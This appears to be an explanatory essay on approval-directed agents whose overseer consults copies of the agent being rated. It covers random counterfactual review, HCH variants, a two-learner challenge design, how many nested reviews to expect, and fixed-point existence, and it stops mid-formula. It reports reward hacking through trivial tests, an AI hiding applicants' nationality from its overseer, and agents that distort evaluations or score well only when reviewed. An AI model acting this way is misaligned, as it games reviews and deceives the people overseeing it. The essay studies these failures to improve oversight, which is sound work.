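# Overseers who consult copies of the agent they are rating

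## Agents that act on predicted approval

An approval-directed agent is a machine that chooses what to do by predicting how a particular person would rate each of its options. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. Within three weeks, he added that the person doing the rating could ask the agent itself for help. This addition is hard to think through because the agent's behaviour, including the help it gives, depends on ratings that themselves depend on more help.

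Christiano was responding to a common assumption among people who worried about AI, which was that sophisticated machines would have objectives and the job was to make those objectives agreeable to humans. Under this assumption, a machine with a slightly wrong objective is dangerous. It has a reason to hide the error and resist anyone who tries to fix it, because once fixed it would stop pursuing its current objective. Christiano asked whether a useful machine needs such an objective at all.

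### Rating actions instead of outcomes

His first essay dates from 1 December 2014 and survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was an online reference site on mathematics and AI alignment). It has two characters: Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an agent. For each action open to it, the agent estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, and a rating is the number he gives, or would give, to a proposed action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R(a) stands for the rating that Hugh's long consideration would produce for action a, and E for the agent's expectation given what it knows, the decision rule is:

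choose the action a for which E[R(a)] is largest.

The rule applies to an action even if Hugh never rates it. Because the rating is hypothetical, one overseer can serve many agents and, in Christiano's picture, spend his time on the beach. If the agent learns from examples, however, Hugh does have to review a random sample of its actions. The agent also doesn't have to contain a simulated Hugh. In the discussion thread *recent ai safety work*, a reader asked how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh's mind. The reply was that an approval-directed agent simulates a person no more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Both make predictions, well or badly, so crude and brilliant systems alike can follow the rule.

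A goal-directed chess program looks for the move that gives it the best chance of winning, while an approval-directed one looks for the move that Hugh would rate highest after studying the position. If Hugh is a strong player, the two will mostly choose the same moves. They differ when a move wins for reasons Hugh would never find, or when a move impresses Hugh but loses. Christiano explicitly concedes that an optimal agent would play moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them.

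In *Act based agents*, a later essay on Arbital, Christiano observed that a person's preferences about a chess game run from narrow to broad. The player may think castling looks best, want to keep the bishop, want to win, want people to respect their research team, and want a fulfilling life. An approval-directed agent works near the narrow end, with preferences about the next move. Such preferences can still be carefully considered. A comment in *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its long-term preference is to win, and its snap preference is the move its neural network proposes without any search. Hugh's considered rating corresponds to the move AlphaZero prefers after a very long search through possible continuations.

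The scale runs from 0 to 1 because the agent is usually unsure what Hugh would say, and Hugh has to rate with that uncertainty in mind. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving high ratings only to crossings that the agent knew to be safe. He can also let the ratings reflect the stakes. If he rates a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and a needless detour 0.995 (illustrative numbers), the detour has a higher expected rating than the crossing, so the agent takes it.

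The main benefit to Hugh of giving up optimal play is that mistakes stay small. Christiano argues that if Hugh rates carelessly, he gets a lackadaisical agent and soon notices, whereas a carelessly specified goal would give him an agent that works against him. The argument is about an agent that acts on a prediction of Hugh's judgement and, on Christiano's account, has no stake in changing it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* uses "approval-directed" for an agent whose goal is to maximise the score it receives from an overseer, and such an agent could gain by influencing the overseer.

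A decade later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) came close to a laboratory test of judging actions one at a time. It cites Christiano's essay as setting out a similar target and turns that target into a training method, which rewards each step for how useful it looks to an overseer and never for what happens afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) also used the reward for the code to train the test-writing step. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With the same rewards, but each step trained only on its own reward, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

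This is decent evidence that step-by-step approval can remove an incentive to cheat across steps. However, the experiment used a two-step task and a model prompted to start out as a bad programmer, and no rater consulted copies of the model.

### The weaker party sets the limit

An approval-directed agent acts only on what looks good both to it and to its overseer, Hugh. Christiano says the quality of its decisions cannot exceed the lesser of the agent's ability and Hugh's. If the agent finds an excellent move whose point Hugh would miss even after long study, it predicts a low rating and plays something else. It also passes over the move if Hugh would recognise its merit but the agent cannot tell that he would. An agent that predicted Hugh perfectly would do whatever Hugh would have told it to do.

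Agents that act on predicted approval can miss good actions that their overseers would not recognize as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to reach. Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), where IDA is the family of training schemes that Christiano later built around approval-direction. In Byrnes's example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a deliberately nonsensical phrase. A human supervisor faced with the real equivalent would have no idea what it meant, let alone whether to approve. Byrnes still thinks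 approval-direction is worth rescuing, but he is not convinced by Christiano's remedies.

The remedies start from the fact that the Hugh in the rule need not be Hugh as he is on an ordinary afternoon. Christiano lists several ways to make him stronger:

- He can think about a decision for much longer than would be practical if he had to make it himself.
- He can have powerful computers, many assistants and even the benefit of hindsight.
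- He can judge at a finer grain, rating a chess program's choices about which lines to explore instead of its final move. With careful thought behind each of billions of small choices, the whole system could be much smarter than he is.
- He can get help from the agent, which could advise him on designing a better overseer, assist him while he rates, or itself oversee a more powerful successor.

Some of these forms of reflection are easier to imagine than to carry out. If the agent learns from ratings that Hugh actually gives, somebody has to do the thinking behind them, so a hypothetical century of thought can't provide training data. Christiano drew this consequence about a year later in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where the reflection shrinks to something like a week of interaction between humans and existing AI systems. The reflection then has to rely much more on help from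 AI.

Christiano says in the same essay that the overseer, Hugh, needs to know everything the AI system knows "and nothing more". He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence and at least as much time to think as the agent, but he need not find out where it is. The essay on act-based agents loosens the requirement so that the user need only be "within striking distance" of the machine, and it would be fine for a person to spend a few days evaluating a decision that the machine made in seconds.

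Rating an agent's actions is much easier than evaluating the whole future of the world, which is roughly what specifying the right goal would require. But as the agent learns more, its overseer needs to know more too, and an overseer who doesn't improve will eventually be less capable than the agent.

### Letting the overseer ask the agent

In "Approval-directed bootstrapping", a post of a few paragraphs from 21 December 2014, Christiano tries to describe an overseer who improves over time. He begins with the idea that a weak agent, by thinking for a long time, can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one smarter still. This continues until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be.

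Christiano then combines the steps of the ladder into one definition. An action's rating is whatever Hugh would say if, instead of the agent taking the action, someone asked him to rate it. While working out his answer, Hugh may consult a new instance of Arthur, meaning a fresh run of the same trained agent with its own question to answer and no memory of other runs. This instance chooses what to tell Hugh the way Arthur chooses any action, by predicting how Hugh would rate each possible reply. To rate a reply, Hugh may consult Arthur again.

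Suppose an agent proposes a change to a hospital's scheduling software. Hugh cannot follow all of the code, so he asks a copy of the agent whether the change could ever double-book an operating theatre. The copy says no, because a certain check prevents it. To judge that answer, Hugh could ask another copy whether the check also covers bookings that someone has cancelled and restored. The second copy's answer is also an action and gets its own rating.

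Nothing in the definition says where this stops. Christiano presents that as a virtue: in principle, he writes, "we have defined the entire infinite regress before Arthur takes his first action." The claim is about what the ratings mean. Nobody has to carry out the endless chain, since the agent only has to predict the number at the top of it. There is a respectable precedent in arithmetic, where the sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is exactly 1 although nobody ever finishes adding. (Other endless sums have no value at all.)

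Christiano expected the arrangement to start weak and improve with training. An agent without training data makes a poor assistant, but as it learns, Hugh and Arthur together become a better judge, from which the agent then learns. The reply in *recent ai safety work* calls this "implicit bootstrapping", because the agent is maximising the approval of the overseer and the agent combined. With unlimited computing power, the result would resemble an emulated person who can start copies of himself and see their outputs immediately, with each copy free to start more. Christiano named a related ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Evan Hubinger's survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), includes a close relative of the 2014 proposal called "approval-based amplification", which trains a model to maximise the approval of an overseer whom the same model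 assists.

### The other regress, at the level of registers

Christiano's first essay also contains a different infinite regress, in a passage headed "Turtles all the way down?". To predict Hugh's ratings, the agent has to decide which calculations to run. It might make those decisions by pursuing a goal, which would bring back the goal-directed machine Christiano was trying to avoid. He suggests making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that the agent would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly.

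The suggestion becomes absurd when applied to the smallest steps of a computation, such as moving data between registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. If that step needed Hugh's approval, the agent would first have to work out whether he would approve, which itself requires moving data between registers. Those moves would need approval too, so the agent would never get started.

Christiano answers that approval-direction does not apply to such low-level operations. The program moves the data because that is the next instruction. A programmer may have chosen the instruction, or a learning process may have favoured some rule of thumb, because it tends to produce actions Hugh would approve of, but the program carries it out without considering Hugh. Goal-directed machines work the same way. A chess program, for example, does not check whether each memory access will help it win.

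The answer is good, but it doesn't resolve the regress of consultations. An explanation of how behaviour is produced can stop at the machine's bottom level, where things simply happen. A consultation, however, is a full decision about what to tell the overseer. It is exactly the sort of decision his approval should govern, and his approval may depend on another consultation. Something else has to end the chain, or give it a definite value if it never ends.

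The proposal may not be well defined, because its definition of the ratings refers to itself. Such a definition can pick out one set of ratings, several, or none, and the bootstrapping post does not establish which. Even if exactly one set exists, an agent might not learn it. The agent starts out not knowing the ratings, the overseer's only assistant knows no more than the agent does, and training could lead the agent and overseer to some other set.

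Christiano calls it "a big open question" whether a person with AI assistants ends up well enough informed to judge what an AI proposes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes approval feedback among its methods but grants that a highly powerful agent could still exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues describe how outside help can fail even without a powerful agent. They imagine an overseer who judges a loan-processing AI by the forecasts of a prediction market. The AI hides each applicant's nationality in its summaries, which it should not do. The traders notice and correctly forecast a high reward, but they have no reason to mention the trick, so the overseer unknowingly approves of it. The traders are at least separate from the AI, whereas Christiano's overseer takes advice from copies of the agent he is rating.

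## How an overseer consults new instances of the agent

Hugh consults copies of the agent only when he reviews one of its actions. Each time the agent needs to act, it proposes an action, and a random draw decides whether the agent goes ahead or Hugh reviews the proposal instead. He reviews perhaps one proposal in a hundred. For each review, he starts as many new instances of the agent as he wants, asks them questions, weighs their answers and scores the proposal. The agent then trains on that score, which helps it predict his ratings a little better.

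A new instance has no memory of other runs, so Hugh has to include whatever it needs in the question, such as the code under discussion and the agent's reasons for wanting to change it.

### Acting as if Hugh will look

Christiano calls this kind of supervision "human in the counterfactual loop", where "counterfactual" refers to what the overseer would say if asked. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* compares it with three familiar arrangements, in which a machine runs unsupervised, does what a person tells it, or runs while a person watches and overrides it when necessary. Under Christiano's alternative, the machine does what it thinks the person would have told it to do, and it consults the person on a tiny fraction of decisions, in his example 0.001%, or one in 100,000. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines. Christiano argues against lowering the rate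 to zero because people who never review anything forget how to do it, and because a weak agent needs the examples.

The machine makes the same kind of prediction whether or not a review follows. It flips a coin that very rarely lands heads, and predicts what the person would say if it landed heads. As long as the machine cannot predict the result of the flip, this is an ordinary conditional prediction, like a forecaster's estimate of tomorrow's temperature if it rains.

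An agent with a 1% chance of review gains nothing from an unreviewed action, because training uses only the scores that Hugh actually gives. It therefore has no reason to gamble on escaping review. A taxpayer might gamble if the tax office audited one return in a hundred, because he keeps the money from an undetected lie. Cutting the agent's review rate to 0.1% leaves it with fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't make bad actions more rewarding.

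The random draw that selects actions for review also has to come after the agent's decision. The reviewed actions are then a random sample of all its actions, and nothing in the situation distinguishes them from the others. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that the agent can't notice any difference between the cases used for training and the rest. An agent that behaves well in the training cases should therefore behave well in the rest. He thinks the precaution is overkill for most present-day purposes, and would be surprised if anyone needed cryptographic random numbers to choose the reviews.

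The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for rare disasters. At a review rate of one in 100,000, an agent would on average make a particular mistake 99,999 times before Hugh reviewed a case of it. That may be tolerable for a misfiled email, but not for a mistake that an agent can make only once. As a partial remedy, Christiano proposes in his first essay on Arbital that Hugh should sometimes make the agent consult him in person in high-stakes settings, even if it already knows what he wants. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists other gaps. An agent may behave badly while it is adjusting to new circumstances, and training may produce a system with some other aim that happens to earn high scores in the reviewed cases.

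Reviewers could also choose cases deliberately instead of at random. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's suggestion that reviewers pick the decisions where feedback would reduce uncertainty the most. In his example, a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert. It has never done anything similar, so it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who studies it and asks the owner how he felt about the interruption. This uses the evaluator's time well, but the cases are no longer a random sample, so the evaluator would never see a decision that the phone was confident about but got wrong.

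### An endless definition and a short computation

The definition of a rating involves an endless chain of consultations, but the agent never has to work through it. When Hugh asks an instance a question, the instance gives the reply it expects Hugh would rate highest, based on its training so far. It doesn't need to start another instance to do this.

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* explains the difference for a program that answers questions. The program keeps a log of past questions and answers. For 99% of new questions, it makes a single prediction of what answer would come next in the log. The other 1% of the time, a person also works through a training question for a few days with the program's help. Each question he asks the program requires one more prediction. When he finishes, the program adds his training question and answer to the log.

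Suppose the person wants to know whether White can force a win from some chess position. He can ask the program about every position that White could reach in one move, and call the original position a win if any of those is a win. For each position, the program predicts in one step, without searching through later moves, what the person would conclude if he studied that position in the same way. If the predictions are right, so is his answer, which goes into the log for the program to learn from.

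In Christiano's first version of this scheme, the program chose its training questions at random from all possible computer files up to a certain size. Nearly all such files are meaningless, so a predictor could handle 99.999% of them correctly and still be wrong about every question that made sense. He fixed this by drawing the training questions from the same distribution as the questions the program really receives, including those that people ask it while they are working out an answer.

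A follow-up, *automated assistants*, applies the repair to an assistant that takes spoken commands. A user says, "Which direction is home?", and with probability 1% the assistant first asks for a demonstration. In half of those cases, it asks him to demonstrate the command he just gave. He tells the assistant to display a map, sees that home is two miles to the northwest, and then enters commands to show an arrow pointing northwest and to say "Northwest". The request for a map is itself a command, which the assistant carries out by predicting what the user would do. Demonstrations can therefore cover the original command, the steps that carry it out, and any commands the user gave along the way.

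Answers to Hugh's consultations also need some chance of review. If he reviewed only the agent's actions in the outside world, he would be relying on a kind of advice he had never checked, from an agent that had never received a score for giving it.

### A software change at three levels

Suppose that the agent proposes a faster way for the hospital's scheduling software to save bookings, and the draw picks this proposal for review. As before, Hugh asks a new instance whether the change could ever double-book an operating theatre. The instance immediately answers that it couldn't, because the software searches for overlapping bookings before it saves a new one. Usually Hugh would end that consultation there, ask other instances about speed and patient records, and might give the change a 0.9.

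This time, the draw also includes the answer about overlaps, so Hugh has to rate it as well as the software change. He asks a new instance which ways of creating a booking skip the search for overlaps. It replies that restoring a cancelled booking does. If a clerk cancels an operation, gives the slot to another patient and then restores the original booking, the theatre is booked for two patients at once.

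Suppose the draw picks this reply too. At the third level, Hugh asks another fresh instance to find the code that restores a cancelled booking, and it returns six lines. Hugh looks them up in the file and reads them himself. They change the booking's status from "cancelled" to "active" and do nothing else. This is a base case, a question he can settle without consulting anyone, so this branch of the chain stops.

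He scores the reply about restored bookings 0.95, the claim that overlaps are impossible 0.1, and the software change 0.2. These numbers are illustrative. Each score goes into the training data.

At a review rate of 1%, the draw has a one in 10,000 chance of picking both a particular answer and a particular reply beneath it, so Hugh would rarely go this deep. The hope is that training makes such deep reviews unnecessary. After enough scores like these, an instance asked about double-booking would ideally mention restored bookings in its first reply, without starting other instances, because it would predict that Hugh would mark down a flat "no".

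Hugh doesn't have to understand the scheduling software before the review begins. *Automated assistants* says that users in general only have to be able to answer questions about a decision if someone asks. They can read the documentation then, or have the assistant brief them on the history. The post leaves open how much it would handicap a system if everything it did had to be explainable in this way.

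### Two learners and a human operator

Christiano later turned the idea into a specific procedure, in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. He says that it corresponds to "some code we could literally write today", although existing learning methods would not handle it very well. It uses two learning programs. A proposes actions, and B decides whether to challenge them. A human operator, who has Hugh's job, gives scores on a scale from -1 to 1. Each time the system needs to act, it goes through the following steps:

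1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system takes the action and moves on.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, the system asks B whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system takes the action and gives B a score of 0.
3. If B does challenge, the system calls the operator and asks her to score both A's proposal and B's challenge.
4. The operator can start any number of further approval-directed agents to help her.
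5. She gives A either 1 or -1, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B either 1 or -1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system takes no action, and goes back to A for a new proposal.

The operator reviews fewer than 1% of A's proposals. If B challenges one in twenty of the proposals that reach it, she reviews one in 2,000. B's scores also discourage frivolous challenges. B earns 0 for staying silent, so a challenge raises its expected score only if the operator is more likely than not to find it appropriate. But because the operator reviews only the proposals that B challenges, she no longer sees a random sample of A's actions, and she may never see a fault that neither A nor B has learned to recognise.

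Step 4 allows the operator to consult other agents, but Christiano adds that it is "critical" that she does, and that she uses them to identify and weigh up possible faults in A's proposal. She can also consult them before the review starts, for instance to look for software faults that A might use to undermine the evaluation. These agents follow the same six steps with one change, which is that they never take the 99% shortcut. B gets a chance to challenge every answer they give. (An earlier version also passed the learners' output through a weaker "watchdog" program, which Christiano has since abandoned.)

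Both learners work from a description of the current situation. Christiano suggests letting A delete parts of the history or write notes for later, and treating these as actions the operator can score like any others. The operator could then supervise what A remembers.

Because of step 6, the operator scores only proposals that the system does not carry out, so a harmful proposal that reaches her does no damage through its effects. But A still has an incentive to produce proposals that distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them, as Christiano points out in his Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction. The operator also has to judge an action from an explanation rather than from its outcome, and good explanations are hard to get for some tasks. Christiano gives the example of a drone. Training it on how well it flies seems much easier than having it explain why a particular movement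 of its motors was right.

### When a consulted answer is itself picked for review

In the hospital example, Hugh was rating a software change when the draw picked one of the answers he was relying on. He could review that answer before returning to the software change, or finish rating the change first. Christiano's designs differ on this.

In the two-learner design, a consulted agent's answer reaches the original review only if B doesn't challenge it. If B does, the operator scores the answer in a nested review, the system discards it, and the agent has to offer another. This delays her original rating, and a nested review may lead to further ones, but each gives her a chance to catch bad advice before she acts on it.

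The scheme in the counterfactual-loop essay on Arbital needs no such delay, because the machine acts on predicted feedback even when the coin comes up heads, and the actual feedback can arrive long after the decision. In Christiano's first essay on approval-directed agents, Hugh can likewise enter a rating for any past moment, including for an action that the agent didn't take. If he were this relaxed about the timing of consultations, he would accept the answer about overlapping bookings, give the software change its 0.9, and discover the problem with restored bookings a week later. By then the 0.9 would be in the training data, and unless he corrected it, the agent would learn from a rating that he no longer believed.

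In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a question that the person asks during a training session gets a single prediction and never starts another session. The program may save the question so that similar ones can come up for training later.

### How many reviews one review can cause

Christiano would consider approval-direction successful if it could do every task that people know how to automate and didn't need many more resources than usual. Reviews that trigger more reviews could prevent this. Under some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate from the rules how many reviews to expect, though this is not a measurement of any real system.

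Suppose that the overseer makes k consultations in every review, and that each answer has a probability p of being reviewed, independently of the others. Nested reviews follow the same rule, with no limit on depth. Let N be the expected number of reviews that result from one review, including the original. The original counts as 1, and it leads on average to kp further reviews, each of which has the same expected total. So

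N = 1 + kpN, which gives N = 1/(1 - kp) if kp is less than 1.

For a review rate of 1%, the results are:

| Consultations per review (k) | Average number of reviews each review directly causes (kp) | Expected total number of reviews (N) | Chance that the reviews come to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | infinite | 100% |
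| 150 | 1.5 | infinite | about 41% |

With 20 consultations per review, about 82% of reviews cause no others, and the average total is only 1.25 reviews. With 100, every chain of reviews still ends, but occasional enormous chains make the average total infinite. With 150, there is a 59% chance that the reviews never end. In that case, if Hugh insists on finishing the nested reviews first, he never gets back to rating the original action. If he reviews consulted answers later, he can finish that rating, but his backlog grows faster than he can clear it.

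The scheme stops saving work before it becomes impossible. With 99 consultations per review, each initial review leads to an expected total of 100 reviews. Since one action in a hundred gets an initial review, Hugh carries out an average of one review per action. That is as much work as reviewing every action himself without any nested reviews.

The least realistic assumption is that k stays the same at every level. Hugh needed to ask a lot about the software change but nothing about six lines of code. If he makes 100 consultations in the original review and the number halves at each level below, the expected total is about 2.6 reviews instead of infinity. An overseer could also review consultations at a lower rate than actions. At Christiano's example rate of 0.001%, the total stays finite for any number of consultations below 100,000, but the agent gets few scores to learn from.

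The two-learner design needs a slightly different formula, because B sees every consulted answer and the operator reviews only those that B challenges. The formula replaces p with q, the proportion of answers that B challenges. Each challenge also leads to a replacement answer. If B challenges replacement answers at the same rate, a single consultation causes an average of q/(1 - q) reviews, and the expected total is finite only when q is below 1/(k + 1). With 20 consultations per review, the limit is about 4.8%, and at a challenge rate of 4% the expected total is 6 reviews.

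At the start of training, A's answers are poor and B has good reason to challenge many of them. If B challenged half, the limit would allow less than one consultation per review on average. The operator would have to start with almost no consultation and increase it as the answers improved.

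## Whether the regress has exactly one answer

An agent can predict Hugh's rating in one step only if there is a rating to predict, and a definition that refers to itself doesn't always pick out exactly one value. For example, "the number that is three more than half of itself" describes only 6, "the number that is three more than itself" describes no number, and "the number that is equal to itself" describes every number.

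### The ratings as an equation

Imagine a table R that lists every situation an instance could face and every reply or action open to it there, with a rating from 0 to 1 beside each. An agent acting on R looks up its situation and takes the option with the highest rating. Now suppose that Hugh rates everything in the table again, and that agents acting on R answer his questions while he does it. Call the table he produces T(R). The regress requires his new ratings to match the ones his helpers were acting on:

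R = T(R).

A table that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. If Hugh's helpers act on it, he gives exactly the ratings they expected.

T covers everything about how Hugh works, including which questions he asks, how far he trusts the replies and when he stops asking. Christiano's proposal doesn't specify any of this. The equation may therefore have one solution, several or none, depending on Hugh's habits, and two overseers who use the same agent can get different results.

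### HCH and its relatives

Most discussion of this regress concerns HCH, which Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016). In it, Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thinks HCH has plenty of problems but knows of no better way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

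Nobody can build a perfect imitation, so Christiano also defines versions that use real components:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction program P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning program A. Its answer is whatever A produces when it tries to get the highest evaluation from a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses the estimates of a prediction market whose traders forecast what a person will say after consulting the same market.

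Max-HCHᴬ is the closest to the 2014 proposal. In it, a person evaluates each answer with help from the system that produced it. A copy in HCH imitates Hugh by giving the answer he would give, while a copy in max-HCHᴬ gives the answer he would rate highest. These can differ if Hugh would prefer an answer that he would never have written.

HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH. Suppose someone asks whether White can force a win from a difficult chess position. To predict HCH, the program P has to estimate what an endless supply of careful people would conclude. It can use any evidence it has, such as evaluations from strong chess programs, and it might well answer that White wins. In HCHᴾ, P predicts the answer of one person who has an afternoon and can ask P questions. If P's replies are muddled, that person will decide that the position is unclear, so P's own weaknesses make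 "unclear" the correct prediction.

Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is much easier to implement, because an experimenter can give a person the program and record what the person concludes, which is impossible with HCH. He makes the same distinction for ratings in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the essay. He thinks an agent that maximised the score HCH would give it is much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ. But HCH never gives anyone a score, so conventional training methods can't produce such an agent.

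Results about imitation can still apply to ratings if Hugh rates each reply by how close it is to the answer he would have given with the agent's help. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a set of proofs about what various training schemes could achieve in theory, uses this rule. Under it, Hugh rates that answer highest, so an agent that maximises his rating behaves like one that imitates him. This doesn't hold if he gives his highest ratings to whatever impresses him most.

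### A tree, a fixed point or a limit

People who discuss HCH may have any of three things in mind.

The regress may be an infinite tree of people, each of whom receives a question, passes other questions to people below, waits for their answers and then replies. Rafael Harth describes it this way in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, with two parameters, the person and the time he gets to think. The scheme has to freeze each person's time until everyone below him has finished, so that it doesn't run out while he waits.

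HCH may also be a fixed point, R = T(R), meaning any set of answers that Hugh would reproduce if his copies gave those answers. This describes a property that the answers must have, but not a process that would produce them.

Alternatively, HCH may be the limit of finite chains. Hugh first rates everything alone, which gives a table R₀. He then rates everything with helpers acting on R₀, which gives R₁ = T(R₀), and repeats the process in the hope that the ratings converge. Harth defines HCHᴾ along these lines. At level 0, the program learns to predict the unaided person, and each later level learns from the one before. Each level needs its own training, so nobody could train the infinitely many levels needed to reach the limit.

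If every branch of the tree ends, the three approaches give the same answer. If each person also asks only finitely many questions, the tree below any question is finite, because an infinite tree must have either infinitely many branches at some point or a branch that never ends. If some branch doesn't end, the people on it wait forever and the tree gives no answer. In that case there may be one fixed point, many, or none, and the finite chains may or may not approach a fixed point.

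### Overseers with too many solutions, or none

The differences are easiest to see when Hugh has only one action to rate and asks one copy what rating the action deserves. Suppose the copy reports r, the rating it is acting on, and let T(r) be the rating Hugh gives after hearing r. Each of the invented overseers below has one simple habit.

| What Hugh does with the copy's rating | T(r) | Solutions of r = T(r) | Successive ratings |
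|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | r | every number from 0 to 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, ... |
| Subtracts it from 1 | 1 - r | 0.5 only | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, ... |
| Averages it with his own view, 0.8 | (0.8 + r)/2 | 0.8 only | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, ... |

If an overseer repeats the rating he hears from his helpers, every rating is a solution. He gives an action 0.2 if they think it deserves 0.2, or 0.9 if they think it deserves 0.9. Both ratings satisfy the definition, but the definition contains no information about the action.

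The overseer who contradicts his helper has no solution if he and the copy can only answer yes or no. If the copy answers "yes", he answers "no", so "yes" is the wrong prediction, and "no" fails for the same reason. This is the liar paradox, the puzzle posed by the sentence "This sentence is false." If they can answer with probabilities, one half is a solution. But if the helper starts at 0.2, Hugh's ratings alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, so repeated consultation doesn't reach the consistent rating.

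The averaging overseer gives the best-behaved results, with exactly one solution that his ratings approach from any starting point. But that solution is 0.8, his own rating before he asked anyone. It would still be 0.8 if he gave the copy 99% of the weight, since 0.8 is the only number that stays the same when he averages it with 0.8. Asking a copy the same question he is trying to answer can therefore make the ratings well defined without improving them.

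In a comment on Christiano's essay, cousin_it argued that HCH probably has many fixed points, and that some may be very strange. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. In another, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists while maintaining that nobody could communicate the proof. He also asked why an approximation of HCH would arrive at a good fixed point, even if one exists.

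Christiano agreed. He replied that if the questions are not well-founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H" (the human). There is then a class of solutions, and if it includes a bad one, someone has to rule it out. He wouldn't rely on a method "magically finding the answer."

The strange solutions can arise even when the overseer takes a precaution that sounds sensible. Suppose Hugh checks a reply by putting the same question to a fresh instance and seeing whether the two agree. This accidentally makes him the overseer who repeats what he hears. If every instance answers "yes", he gives "yes" full marks, but he would do the same for "no" or a line of gibberish if every instance gave that answer, so all three solutions are consistent.

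This considerably weakens Christiano's 2014 claim that his definition covers the whole regress before the agent takes its first action. The definition does so for some overseers, but for others many different sets of ratings satisfy it, and something outside the definition has to determine which set is used.

### When a solution has to exist

If Hugh has a single rating to give and T is continuous, there must be at least one solution. Continuous means that a small enough change in the copy's rating produces only a small change in Hugh's. T(0) can't be below 0 and T(1) can't be above 1, so as r goes from 0 to 1, T(r) starts at or above r and finishes at or below it. Since T has no jumps, T(r) must equal r somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to any finite number of ratings. It guarantees that a solution exists, but not that there is only one or that the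 ratings will settle on it. The overseers in the table are all continuous, including the one with infinitely many solutions and the one whose ratings never settle.

Unfortunately, approval-directed agents aren't continuous, because they always take the action with the highest expected rating. If an instance expects 0.501 for "yes" and 0.499 for "no", it answers "yes" every time. If those ratings change to 0.499 and 0.501, it answers "no" every time. This tiny change reverses the answer Hugh hears, and his own ratings may change just as much.

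Such a jump can leave the equation with no solution. Suppose Hugh's ratings are contrary as well. When a copy answers "yes", he rates "no" 1 and "yes" 0, and when it answers "no", he does the reverse. If the copy expects a higher rating for "yes", it says "yes", and its expectation is wrong. The same happens with "no". If it expects equal ratings and always says "yes" in a tie, its expectation is also wrong.

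The agent can avoid the problem by answering at random when replies tie. If it says "yes" half the time, Hugh gives each reply an average rating of 0.5, so the replies are tied and the agent can choose randomly between them. Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, covers this case because it allows an agent to choose tied options in any proportions, which fills in the gap where the behaviour would otherwise jump. Like Brouwer's theorem, it guarantees that a solution exists but not that there is only one.

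*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies this idea to programs that consult predictions of each other. If two such programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. The paper's solution is an imaginary device, called an oracle, that any program can consult. A program asks the oracle whether another program M, which may consult the same oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is higher than p and "no" if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

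The random answers deal with the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that an oracle can satisfy these rules for every such program at once.

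They also show how an agent could use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the agent's payoffs from the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write a program that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ - u₀ + 1)/2.

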